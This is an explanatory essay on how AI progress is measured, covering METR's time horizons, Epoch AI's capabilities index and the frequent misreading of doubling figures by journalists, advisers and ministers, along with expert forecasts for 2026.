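In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI ability, Lewis (2026) uses temperature to explain the role of zero in a scale. A rise from 1°C to 2°C does not make anything twice as hot, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same change is from about 274 K to 275 K, a rise of 0.4%.

A scale with a true zero is a ratio scale. Amounts on it can double, and percentages and growth factors make sense. FLOP, dollars and numbers of chips are on ratio scales. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so people can compare differences on it but not ratios of levels. The share of test tasks that a model solves has a true zero as a score, so 20% is twice 10%, but it cannot exceed 100%.

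Because a test score cannot exceed 100%, its growth slows well before it reaches that limit. Suppose a model's ability rises in equal steps and its score follows the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians usually assume for tests. Successive scores might be 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although ability rises steadily. Near the top, the share of tasks failed is more informative. It falls from 27% to 12%, 5% and 2%, more than halving each time.

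| Measure | What zero means | Sensible statement | Statement to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No calculation | "Compute grew 5x" | "The model is 5 times better" |
| Time horizon | Tasks of no length | "The length of task doubled" | "AI became twice as able" |
| ECI | Nothing in particular | "The best score rose 15 points" | "AI is 10% more capable" |
| Share of tasks solved | No tasks solved | "The score rose from 88% to 95%" | "Smaller gains prove that AI is stalling" |

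### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Time Horizon 1.1, the version of January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's "human time". For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's value instead.
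2. Each AI model attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The time the AI takes does not count.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through a 50% chance of success.

The curve has the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t,

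where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number a reflects how strong the model is, and b how quickly its success rate drops as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and its odds of success halve whenever tasks become twice as long. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) extended a similar curve to 99% success and got a horizon of under a minute.

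METR fits the models' horizons without using their release dates. When it then plots the results against those dates, the horizons grow roughly exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but accept that this growth is a finding from the data.

### Why twice the horizon is not twice the ability

In the formula, a model's strength, a, is in the exponent, so each equal step in a multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the strengths, which they estimated with a more flexible statistical model. After rescaling, the strengths looked almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis. The same results can therefore appear as a steady rise in strength or as exponential growth in task length. Lewis finds much the same with raw scores, where each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share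 of METR's tasks solved.

Lewis argues that treating the horizon as ability leads to absurd conclusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more ability than all of AI research up to Opus 4.5. By Lewis's rule of thumb, the update raised the share of tasks solved by about 8 percentage points.

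His explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A child might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a mathematics PhD student answers quickly, but few people would say the student is thousands of times better at mathematics.

Lewis concedes that time could still be the right measure of usefulness, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But usefulness has not closely followed the time horizon either. Horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025–26, while METR's heavily caveated estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a gain of about 20%.

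Two increases in the time horizon by the same factor may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement could carry a model across most of that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How the ECI works

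The ECI combines about 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, and about 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a simple average would be unfair. Epoch AI instead assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together by looking for those that best reproduce the known scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way and can compare players who have never met.

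The predictions depend only on the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding 100 to every C and every D leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI has to choose where to put zero and how large to make a point. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version of Epoch's scale and 150 on a later one.

A rise from 150 to 165 is 10%, but if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same rise would be from 50 to 65, or 30%. The percentage therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The rise is 15 points in both cases, and a reader only needs to know what a point represents. Among the models that METR tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year is three doublings, which makes the horizon eight times as long each year.

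### What "90% faster" means

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Over two years, the faster rate would add 30 points instead of 16. The 90% is the increase in the yearly gain and does not mean that models became 90% more capable. This percentage is meaningful on an interval scale because the ratio of two gains does not depend on where zero is or how large a point is.

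METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR also described this as two years of historical progress in one year, which readers are less likely to mistake for a near-doubling of ability. Outsiders cannot fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

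Lewis doubts that each ECI point represents the same gain in ability. The logistic curve used to fit the scores is a convention, and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits them just as well but would space the models differently. He also suspects that new tests account for some of the acceleration in 2024. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from then on test mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suit newer models. They also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks.

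Time horizons also grew faster from around 2024, but this may not confirm the acceleration. METR's short and long tasks come mostly from different collections, and Lewis argues that the long ones probably separate models more sharply too, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Until someone settles the question, it is safer to say "the best score rose faster" than "AI progress sped up by 90%".

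### From a seven-month doubling to "5,000 times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from METR's early finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. They conclude that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year". They write that if the trend continues, AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5 by 2030.

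The arithmetic is correct. Doubling every seven months is growth of 3.3x a year, and growth of 5,000x takes 12.3 doublings, or a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

METR measured the length of tasks, in human time, that models complete at a given success rate (80% in the projection by O'Neill and colleagues). O'Neill and colleagues first call this length "task difficulty" and then "AI capabilities", and keep the same growth rate throughout. This fails because nothing in METR's data shows that a task twice as long is twice as difficult, or that a model that can do it is twice as capable.

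Other figures in the same article show the problem. If AI in 2030 is 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, then GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. Yet the article reports that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, about twice as much, on a test framework covering ten kinds of thinking. By that measure, no AI could be more than 3.7 times as capable as GPT-4, because scores stop at 100%.

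On the ECI, where each doubling of the horizon corresponds to five points, a 200-fold increase adds about 38 points, which would raise GPT-5's score of 150 to 188. Making the same mistake with this scale would lead to a different claim, that AI in 2030 will be 25% more capable than GPT-5.

A writer can state the projection correctly in terms of task length. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes, so its 80% horizon was probably around 1 minute. Five thousand times that is 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The writer could then make a forecast that is still striking and that people will be able to check: "If the trend continues, by 2030 AI will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person about two weeks."

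Even if the trend applied to real-world tasks, which O'Neill and colleagues caution it may not, it would not support the claim "5,000 times more capable". The mistake is common. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, said AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months.

Jaime Sevilla worries that "100 times the compute" suggests a model 100 times better. That inference would be the same mistake, made with an input instead of a test result. Compute has a true zero, so the multiple is valid for compute, but it doesn't measure how much more capable the model is. Effective compute has the same limit, as Lewis points out. A model trained with ten times the effective compute should be better, but there is no reason to expect it to be ten times better.

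### METR's list of limitations

In January 2026 METR published a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, who thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. The horizon is the amount of human work that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. People often misread it as how long an AI can work on its own, but the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

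The estimates are also imprecise. METR's original method gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author could not tell whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. One reason is that few long tasks have measured human times. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

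The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the slope of the trend line would stay the same. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but this possible bias remains untested.

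Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen. According to the note, one 2025 model has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. By contrast, Ho says that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Anyone who writes that "AI can do one-hour tasks" therefore needs to name the kind of task.

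An employer also cannot hand an AI every task shorter than its time horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's tasks are self-contained, while much ordinary work depends on context. Ho uses email as an example. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, but an AI often lacks the earlier conversations and personal preferences that a good reply depends on.

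METR's note adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix. The note still supports the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, and the forecast that horizons will reach a month of work (167 hours) in 2030 if that trend continues.

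### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

By late 2026, OpenAI and Google had published data on how often AI completes real tasks inside their own companies. Naam used the data to estimate 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The horizons he estimated from ECI scores and METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

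Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a company's researchers know their own code. On maintenance tasks for METR's own software, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had recruited. A task rated at an hour on the benchmark could therefore take an insider six minutes. That would leave a factor of three to four to be explained by Naam's other reason, that real work is messier than a benchmark.

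Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which matters more for forecasts because a constant gap would only delay the date at which AI reaches a given horizon on real work. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted a constant gap in a 2025 discussion of Ho's article. He expected tasks closer to economic value to be harder for AI by a constant factor, but expected AI to improve on them at a similar rate. Another commenter expected slower improvement on these tasks, which Naam now reports for OpenAI's models at 80% success.

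At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures look much better. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from March to October agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through these figures, treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, gives the following horizons:

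| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6x |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3x |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This is possible because agents improved most on long tasks, which made the curve flatter. The 80% row is less reliable because it lies far outside the range of the two groups, but it agrees with Naam's estimate. A writer could support either side of the argument by choosing which row to quote, so a horizon should always come with its success rate.

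The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over these kinds of work.

METR has since extended its tests towards this kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design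 new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks allow METR to measure stronger models, but they don't ensure that each doubling represents the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI may be different among long tasks. If tasks that take people one to four weeks were all about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise a model's measured time horizon from one week to four, and the chart would show two doublings.

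## How the press and policymakers have read AI growth figures

METR published its time-horizon chart on 19 March 2025 and reported that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. A tweet about it spread widely, and the *Financial Times* soon covered the chart. By April 2026, AI researchers and Wall Street investors were obsessed with it, according to a *New York Times* column reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The column added that people who said the chart was holding up the global stock market might be exaggerating only slightly.

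Journalists, investors and policy writers have misread the chart in several ways. Individual articles can show which misreadings occur, but not how common they are.

METR caused some of the confusion itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's technical paper for stating its limits carefully but complained that METR's blog and tweets left them out. In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the AI publication *Transformer*, Nathan Witkin quoted the summary on METR's website, which gives the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents "can complete" without adding that the agents fail at such tasks half the time.

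### Task length read as working time

METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task. In May 2026 the investment newsletter Banyan Hill told its readers that the time horizon was how long an AI can work before it starts making mistakes. On this reading, a model with a one-hour horizon can work alone for an hour, and in a few years later models will work for days. But METR's data don't show how long a model can work.

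Banyan Hill also combined the growth rate with an out-of-date time horizon. It said some AI systems could now stay on track for nearly an hour, but METR's latest time horizon was about 16 hours. The difference is at least four doublings, or 28 months of growth at the rate the newsletter quoted.

A writer can explain the method correctly and still encourage this misreading. The *New York Times* column explains that METR timed human experts, but it first tells readers that what they really want to know is how long AI agents can work before getting stuck.

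### Software tasks read as all work

In 2025 Marcus and Davis quoted a tweet predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" that take people over an hour. METR had tested mostly software and research tasks.

The journalist Derek Thompson begins his list of myths about the chart with a version of this misreading, that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs (*The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, 2026). He thinks a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. He also quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph".

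*MIT Technology Review* called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and the *New York Times* column repeats the phrase. According to the column, optimists cite the chart as proof that machines will soon do most of what a skilled person can, while people worried about AI safety cite it as proof of coming catastrophe. The columnist points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

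### 50% success read as reliability

METR's researchers use "50% reliability" to mean a 50% success rate. A journalist who drops the number and keeps the word almost reverses the meaning. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially*, from mid-2025, says that models should be able to complete much longer tasks by 2030 "with 50 percent reliability". But the magazine's interview with Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, opens by saying that models can "reliably complete" longer and longer tasks.

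The same mistake appears in the *New York Times* column and in *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay that defends the chart. METR's choice of word probably caused it, since the writers were not all trying to make AI look more impressive.

In 2025, models could reliably complete only tasks much shorter than the headline time horizon of about an hour. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reported that models succeeded nearly every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, but only about 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than four hours.

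A Sky News report of February 2026, carried by Coast FM, correctly explained that a model at its 50% horizon fails as often as it succeeds, and that a business with that failure rate wouldn't last long. But the report went too far when it concluded that AI progress "could just as easily be slowing down". Joel Becker of METR had told Sky that his team was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements because the range of possible values for the newest model was so wide. An uncertain value for one model is weak evidence about a trend fitted to many models, and Becker himself said that progress was accelerating.

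Becker had also stopped paying into a pension because of the trend. METR's staff are cautious about the chart's precision, but several are alarmed about where AI is heading, and a journalist can quote them accurately on either. The *New York Times* column includes both. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said she wasn't sure how long the trend would last. When the columnist asked METR's researchers how likely AI was to start rapidly improving itself that year, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

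### One measure read as capability

METR's result can become a claim about AI in general after very few retellings. *IEEE Spectrum* wrote that "according to a metric it devised", METR had found the capabilities of leading language models doubling every seven months. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (3 July 2025) summarised that article. It began with models' "abilities" doubling every seven months and explained the measure only in the next paragraph. *Live Science* replaced length with complexity in its headline, which has AI handling tasks "twice as complex", although a task can be long without being complex.

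The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research that applied METR's method to hacking. According to the article, the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours. A reader who sees only the headline would not know that the doubling refers to task length.

News reports can also confuse a faster rate with a higher level. In November 2026 METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". That wording is defensible, but readers could also take it to mean that Anthropic was releasing twice as many models. The Indian Express quoted the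 1.9x figure with its confidence interval, but also reported that employees using Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, so a reader looking for a single number for the speed of AI progress could easily pick the wrong one.

Neither number measures danger. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

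### "250 times more capable"

In spring 2026 Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, wrote that the best AI models would be "250 times more capable" by the 2028 US presidential election. His article, *The Coming AI Backlash*, argues that AI will dominate that election. He based the 250-fold figure on two studies he did not name, which found capabilities doubling about every four months since 2024.

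The number comes from eight doublings, which multiply the starting value by 256. At four months per doubling, that takes 32 months, roughly the time from March 2026 to the November 2028 election.

The description fits two estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models. The Institute's own tests of hacking tasks gave a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated 4.2 months over the same period from METR's data on software tasks. If these are McGuire's sources, the doubling refers to the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in two technical fields, and a 256-fold increase in that length does not mean that models are 256 times as capable.

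Rounding also had a large effect on the total:

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 32 months |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 256x |
| 4.2 months | 197x |
| 4.7 months | 112x |
| 8 months | 16x |

The last row uses the Institute's estimate from November 2025. An analyst making the same forecast six months earlier, using only the hacking tests, would have got a total one-sixteenth as large.

Expressed as task length, the claim would be that AI could go from software tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work, at a 50% success rate. Readers can picture that and more easily see what is doubtful about it. One of the chart's creators explained in a note published by METR (2026) that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require working with others. He couldn't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon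 would need a manager's feedback or could do the whole job alone.

On 4 June 2026 mguhlin, a blogger who writes about education, repeated the claim in *MyNotes:Doubling Growth*. The post calls it "eye-opening" and copies McGuire's sentences, which don't mention tasks, success rates or software, so a reader of the blog could not have worked out what was supposed to grow 250-fold.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described growth by the same factor very differently. In autumn 2026, he wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the amount of human work AI could do had doubled eight times, from a four-minute task to a 17-hour one. He was describing past growth, and he gave the starting level, the final level and the 50% success rate. Readers can check the arithmetic, since four minutes doubled eight times is 17 hours and 4 minutes.

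Mollick's version still leaves out that the tasks were mostly in software, and its starting date is unclear. He counts the doublings from GPT-4's release in March 2023, but also says that AI could do a four-minute task "in 2024". Measured to April 2026, the doubling time is 4.6 months if the count starts at GPT-4's release and three months if it starts in spring 2024. Readers therefore need exact dates for the start and end levels to work out the rate.

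### Critics and defenders of the chart

Marcus and Davis object to the vertical axis. They argue that word-counting and question-answering tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds or 20 minutes, depending on which examples METR picked. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah".

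A year later, Marcus responded to METR's 16-hour result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which focused on extrapolation and the success rate. He wrote that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will not keep doubling until college, and called the belief that such trends must continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy". He also argued that METR's test would still have plenty of room to measure better models if it required 80% success instead of 50%. Raising the threshold isn't enough on every test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the AI Security Institute's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, so the Institute could hardly measure its time horizon even at 80%.

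Witkin makes the most detailed case against the chart. In its own paper, METR rated tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how much they resembled real work, and no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Some tasks had solutions online that models could have memorised. For many tasks, METR had completion times from only about three people, recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that only the fastest could win, so most could earn more by working slowly.

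Defenders often reply that such errors move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin disagrees, because he expects specialists to be much faster than METR's recruits on long tasks but not on very short ones, which would make the trend shallower. METR's researcher points out in the note that the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, which is a reason to think the effect is limited. Suppose specialists needed a tenth as long as the recruits for the longest tasks and the same time for the shortest, with the difference growing steadily in between. The range would shrink from a factor of 10,000 to 1,000, and a seven-month doubling time would become about nine months, which is noticeably slower but still fast exponential growth.

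Witkin concludes that people should discard the chart. A commenter on his article thought the chart clearly contained some information, so the better question was how much it should change people's minds. The commenter also asked critics to make specific predictions that METR could test.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls task length the best current measure of AI autonomy. It accuses doubters of "exponential blindness", citing researchers at the University of Pennsylvania who argued that the trend was about to level off. The term doesn't quite fit, because participants in psychologists' studies of the bias misjudged how far a given rate of growth would go, whereas the Pennsylvania researchers doubted that the rate would last.

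Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, values the chart but agrees that it leaves out a lot. He writes that most valuable work is not made up of well-defined, hour-long tasks, which helps explain why AI had not yet automated much office work. He thinks that could change if AI can handle longer tasks.

### How the UK AI Security Institute words growth

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says in its summary that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says more precisely that the duration of some cyber tasks that AI can complete without human direction is roughly doubling every eight months. It also reports that the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%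 in 2025. That rate cannot keep doubling, because one more doubling would bring it to about 100%.

Two outlets were each as precise as the text they followed. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* reported that performance was doubling in "some critical areas", while DIGIT used the press release's wording about cyber tasks. The government had also issued a *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which says the report is meant to "cut through hype and misinformation".

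The Institute's May 2026 post was much more careful. It explains that one result means Claude Sonnet 4.5 should complete about four out of five hacking tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. This applies in the Institute's test set-up, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks that resemble those tested. The post adds that the fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

The same post reports the change in the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which is equivalent to going from 2.8x growth a year to 5.9x. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but the Institute said it was too early to tell whether they marked a new one.

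CyberScoop explained correctly that the horizon is based on how long a task takes a human expert, and rounded the new doubling time to five months. Other outlets changed the meaning:

- Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted the Institute's figures exactly, but described the horizon as how long AI systems can carry out tasks.
- ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* said that newer models had doubled the length of task "in just 4.7 months", as if there had been a single doubling and not an average rate since late 2024.
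- CSO Online (2026) wrote that the "difficulty" of tasks was doubling, every eight months in November and every 4.7 months by February.

The Institute made its estimates in November 2025 and the following February, but the newer one covers models released since late 2024, so much of its data comes from before November 2025. CSO Online's use of the estimate dates makes it look as if progress sped up sharply over one winter. The Institute encouraged this reading by calling the new figure "an acceleration" from the old one without saying what period the old one covered. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the change came from faster progress and how much from measuring the trend over a different period.

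### What ministers and policy advisers have said

UK ministers have often described growth without giving a rate. Early in 2025 a ministerial letter published by UK Parliament reported a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities "most relevant to national security". In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used nearly the same phrase in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He also referred to the previous 18 months, but to AI capabilities in general.

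Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that in January 2026 a minister in the House of Lords again spoke of the past 18 months, saying that the Institute had reported a "sharp rise" in capabilities and that continued growth was "almost certain". The Institute had published its eight-month doubling time only weeks before. At that rate, the cyber tasks AI can complete would have become nearly five times as long in 18 months, which would have been more informative than "sharp rise". The minister also sounded more certain than the government had in its press release, where it said that the Institute's report was "not a prediction about the future".

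Dates can also change when one speaker repeats another. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* reports another Lords exchange, from early 2026, in which a minister said that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. The next speaker thanked the minister for indicating that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" over the next couple of years. The second speaker had turned a possibility that some experts accept into an expectation, and had made the date about two years earlier.

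David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on the *All-In* podcast in May 2025 that models, chips and data centres would each become 100 times more powerful in four years, for a combined "million x increase" (recorded by the unofficial tracker All-In Predictions, 2025). The multiplication is correct, but the factors may overlap. Epoch AI's figure for the largest data centre, a doubling every seven months, implies about 116x growth in four years, close to his 100x, but it already includes faster chips. If Sacks meant the data centres' computing capacity, he counted the chips twice, and his own numbers give a total of 10,000x.

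Policy advisers have used doubling times more directly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. These figures look like rounded versions of METR's long-run trend and the AI Security Institute's 4.7-month estimate. If so, the comparison is misleading, because METR's trend starts in 2019 and the Institute's in late 2024. Over the shorter period, task length doubled faster in software (every 4.2 months) than in cybersecurity (every 4.7 months).

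### Whether the wording has changed a decision

No government decision is known to have depended on the wording of an AI growth figure. The AI Security Institute says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses. This connects the measurements to official advice, but there is no evidence that the advice would have been different if the Institute had written "5.9x a year" instead of "every 4.7 months".

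Advocates use the figures to argue for particular policies. McGuire used his 250-fold claim to support a call for safety testing and other regulation, but his article also relies on opinion polls, job losses and AI's use in war, so any influence it had would be hard to trace to that number. The *New York Times* column says that chief executives have made "radical shifts in strategy" because AI might one day replace whole departments, but it doesn't name them or say which figures they saw.

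## Surveys of what people expect of AI growth

People in psychology experiments underestimate exponential growth. O'Neill and colleagues write that people tend to predict linear change, and that AI may be another case of "humanity not understanding the exponential function". Forecasting surveys are one way to check this, but a low forecast alone does not show the bias, because a forecaster may understand where a growth rate leads and doubt that it will last.

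### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The best data come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers), 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had taken an especially active part in earlier research. The Institute weights the public group's answers to match the population, but its members probably still know more about AI than most people.

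Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would achieve on METR's tests by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts, but not the number of people who answered, the exact question text, or whether panellists saw METR's chart, which would have shown them the trend. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the survey, the number who had also completed the first one. For comparison, the Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) used answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

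The end of December is 8.4 months after 20 April. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, METR's long-run rate, it grows from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in that time. If it doubles every 4.2 months, the AI Security Institute's estimate for the period since late 2024, it reaches 6 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
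| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |

The experts and superforecasters therefore gave almost exactly the answer that exponential growth at the older rate implies. If their forecasts turn out too low, the most likely reason is that they assumed too low a growth rate.

But the medians do not prove that panellists were thinking exponentially either. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months and had just risen from 45 minutes to 1.5 hours. Someone who expected it to rise by another 45 minutes in each of the next two 4.2-month periods would forecast 3 hours, which is the public's median. Over such a short time, a straight line based on fast recent growth ends up close to an exponential curve based on slower long-run growth.

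On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This record was already above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'. Later models can only raise the record, so the final figure for the year will be at least this high. But METR added much longer tasks to its tests in November, so the final figure may not be strictly comparable with the 1.5-hour baseline.

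The Mythos result also shows how much a forecast depends on its start date. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours on 20 April gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, but starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May gives 6.7 hours. The record rises in jumps when new models come out, so it can be well below the trend just before a jump and well above it just after.

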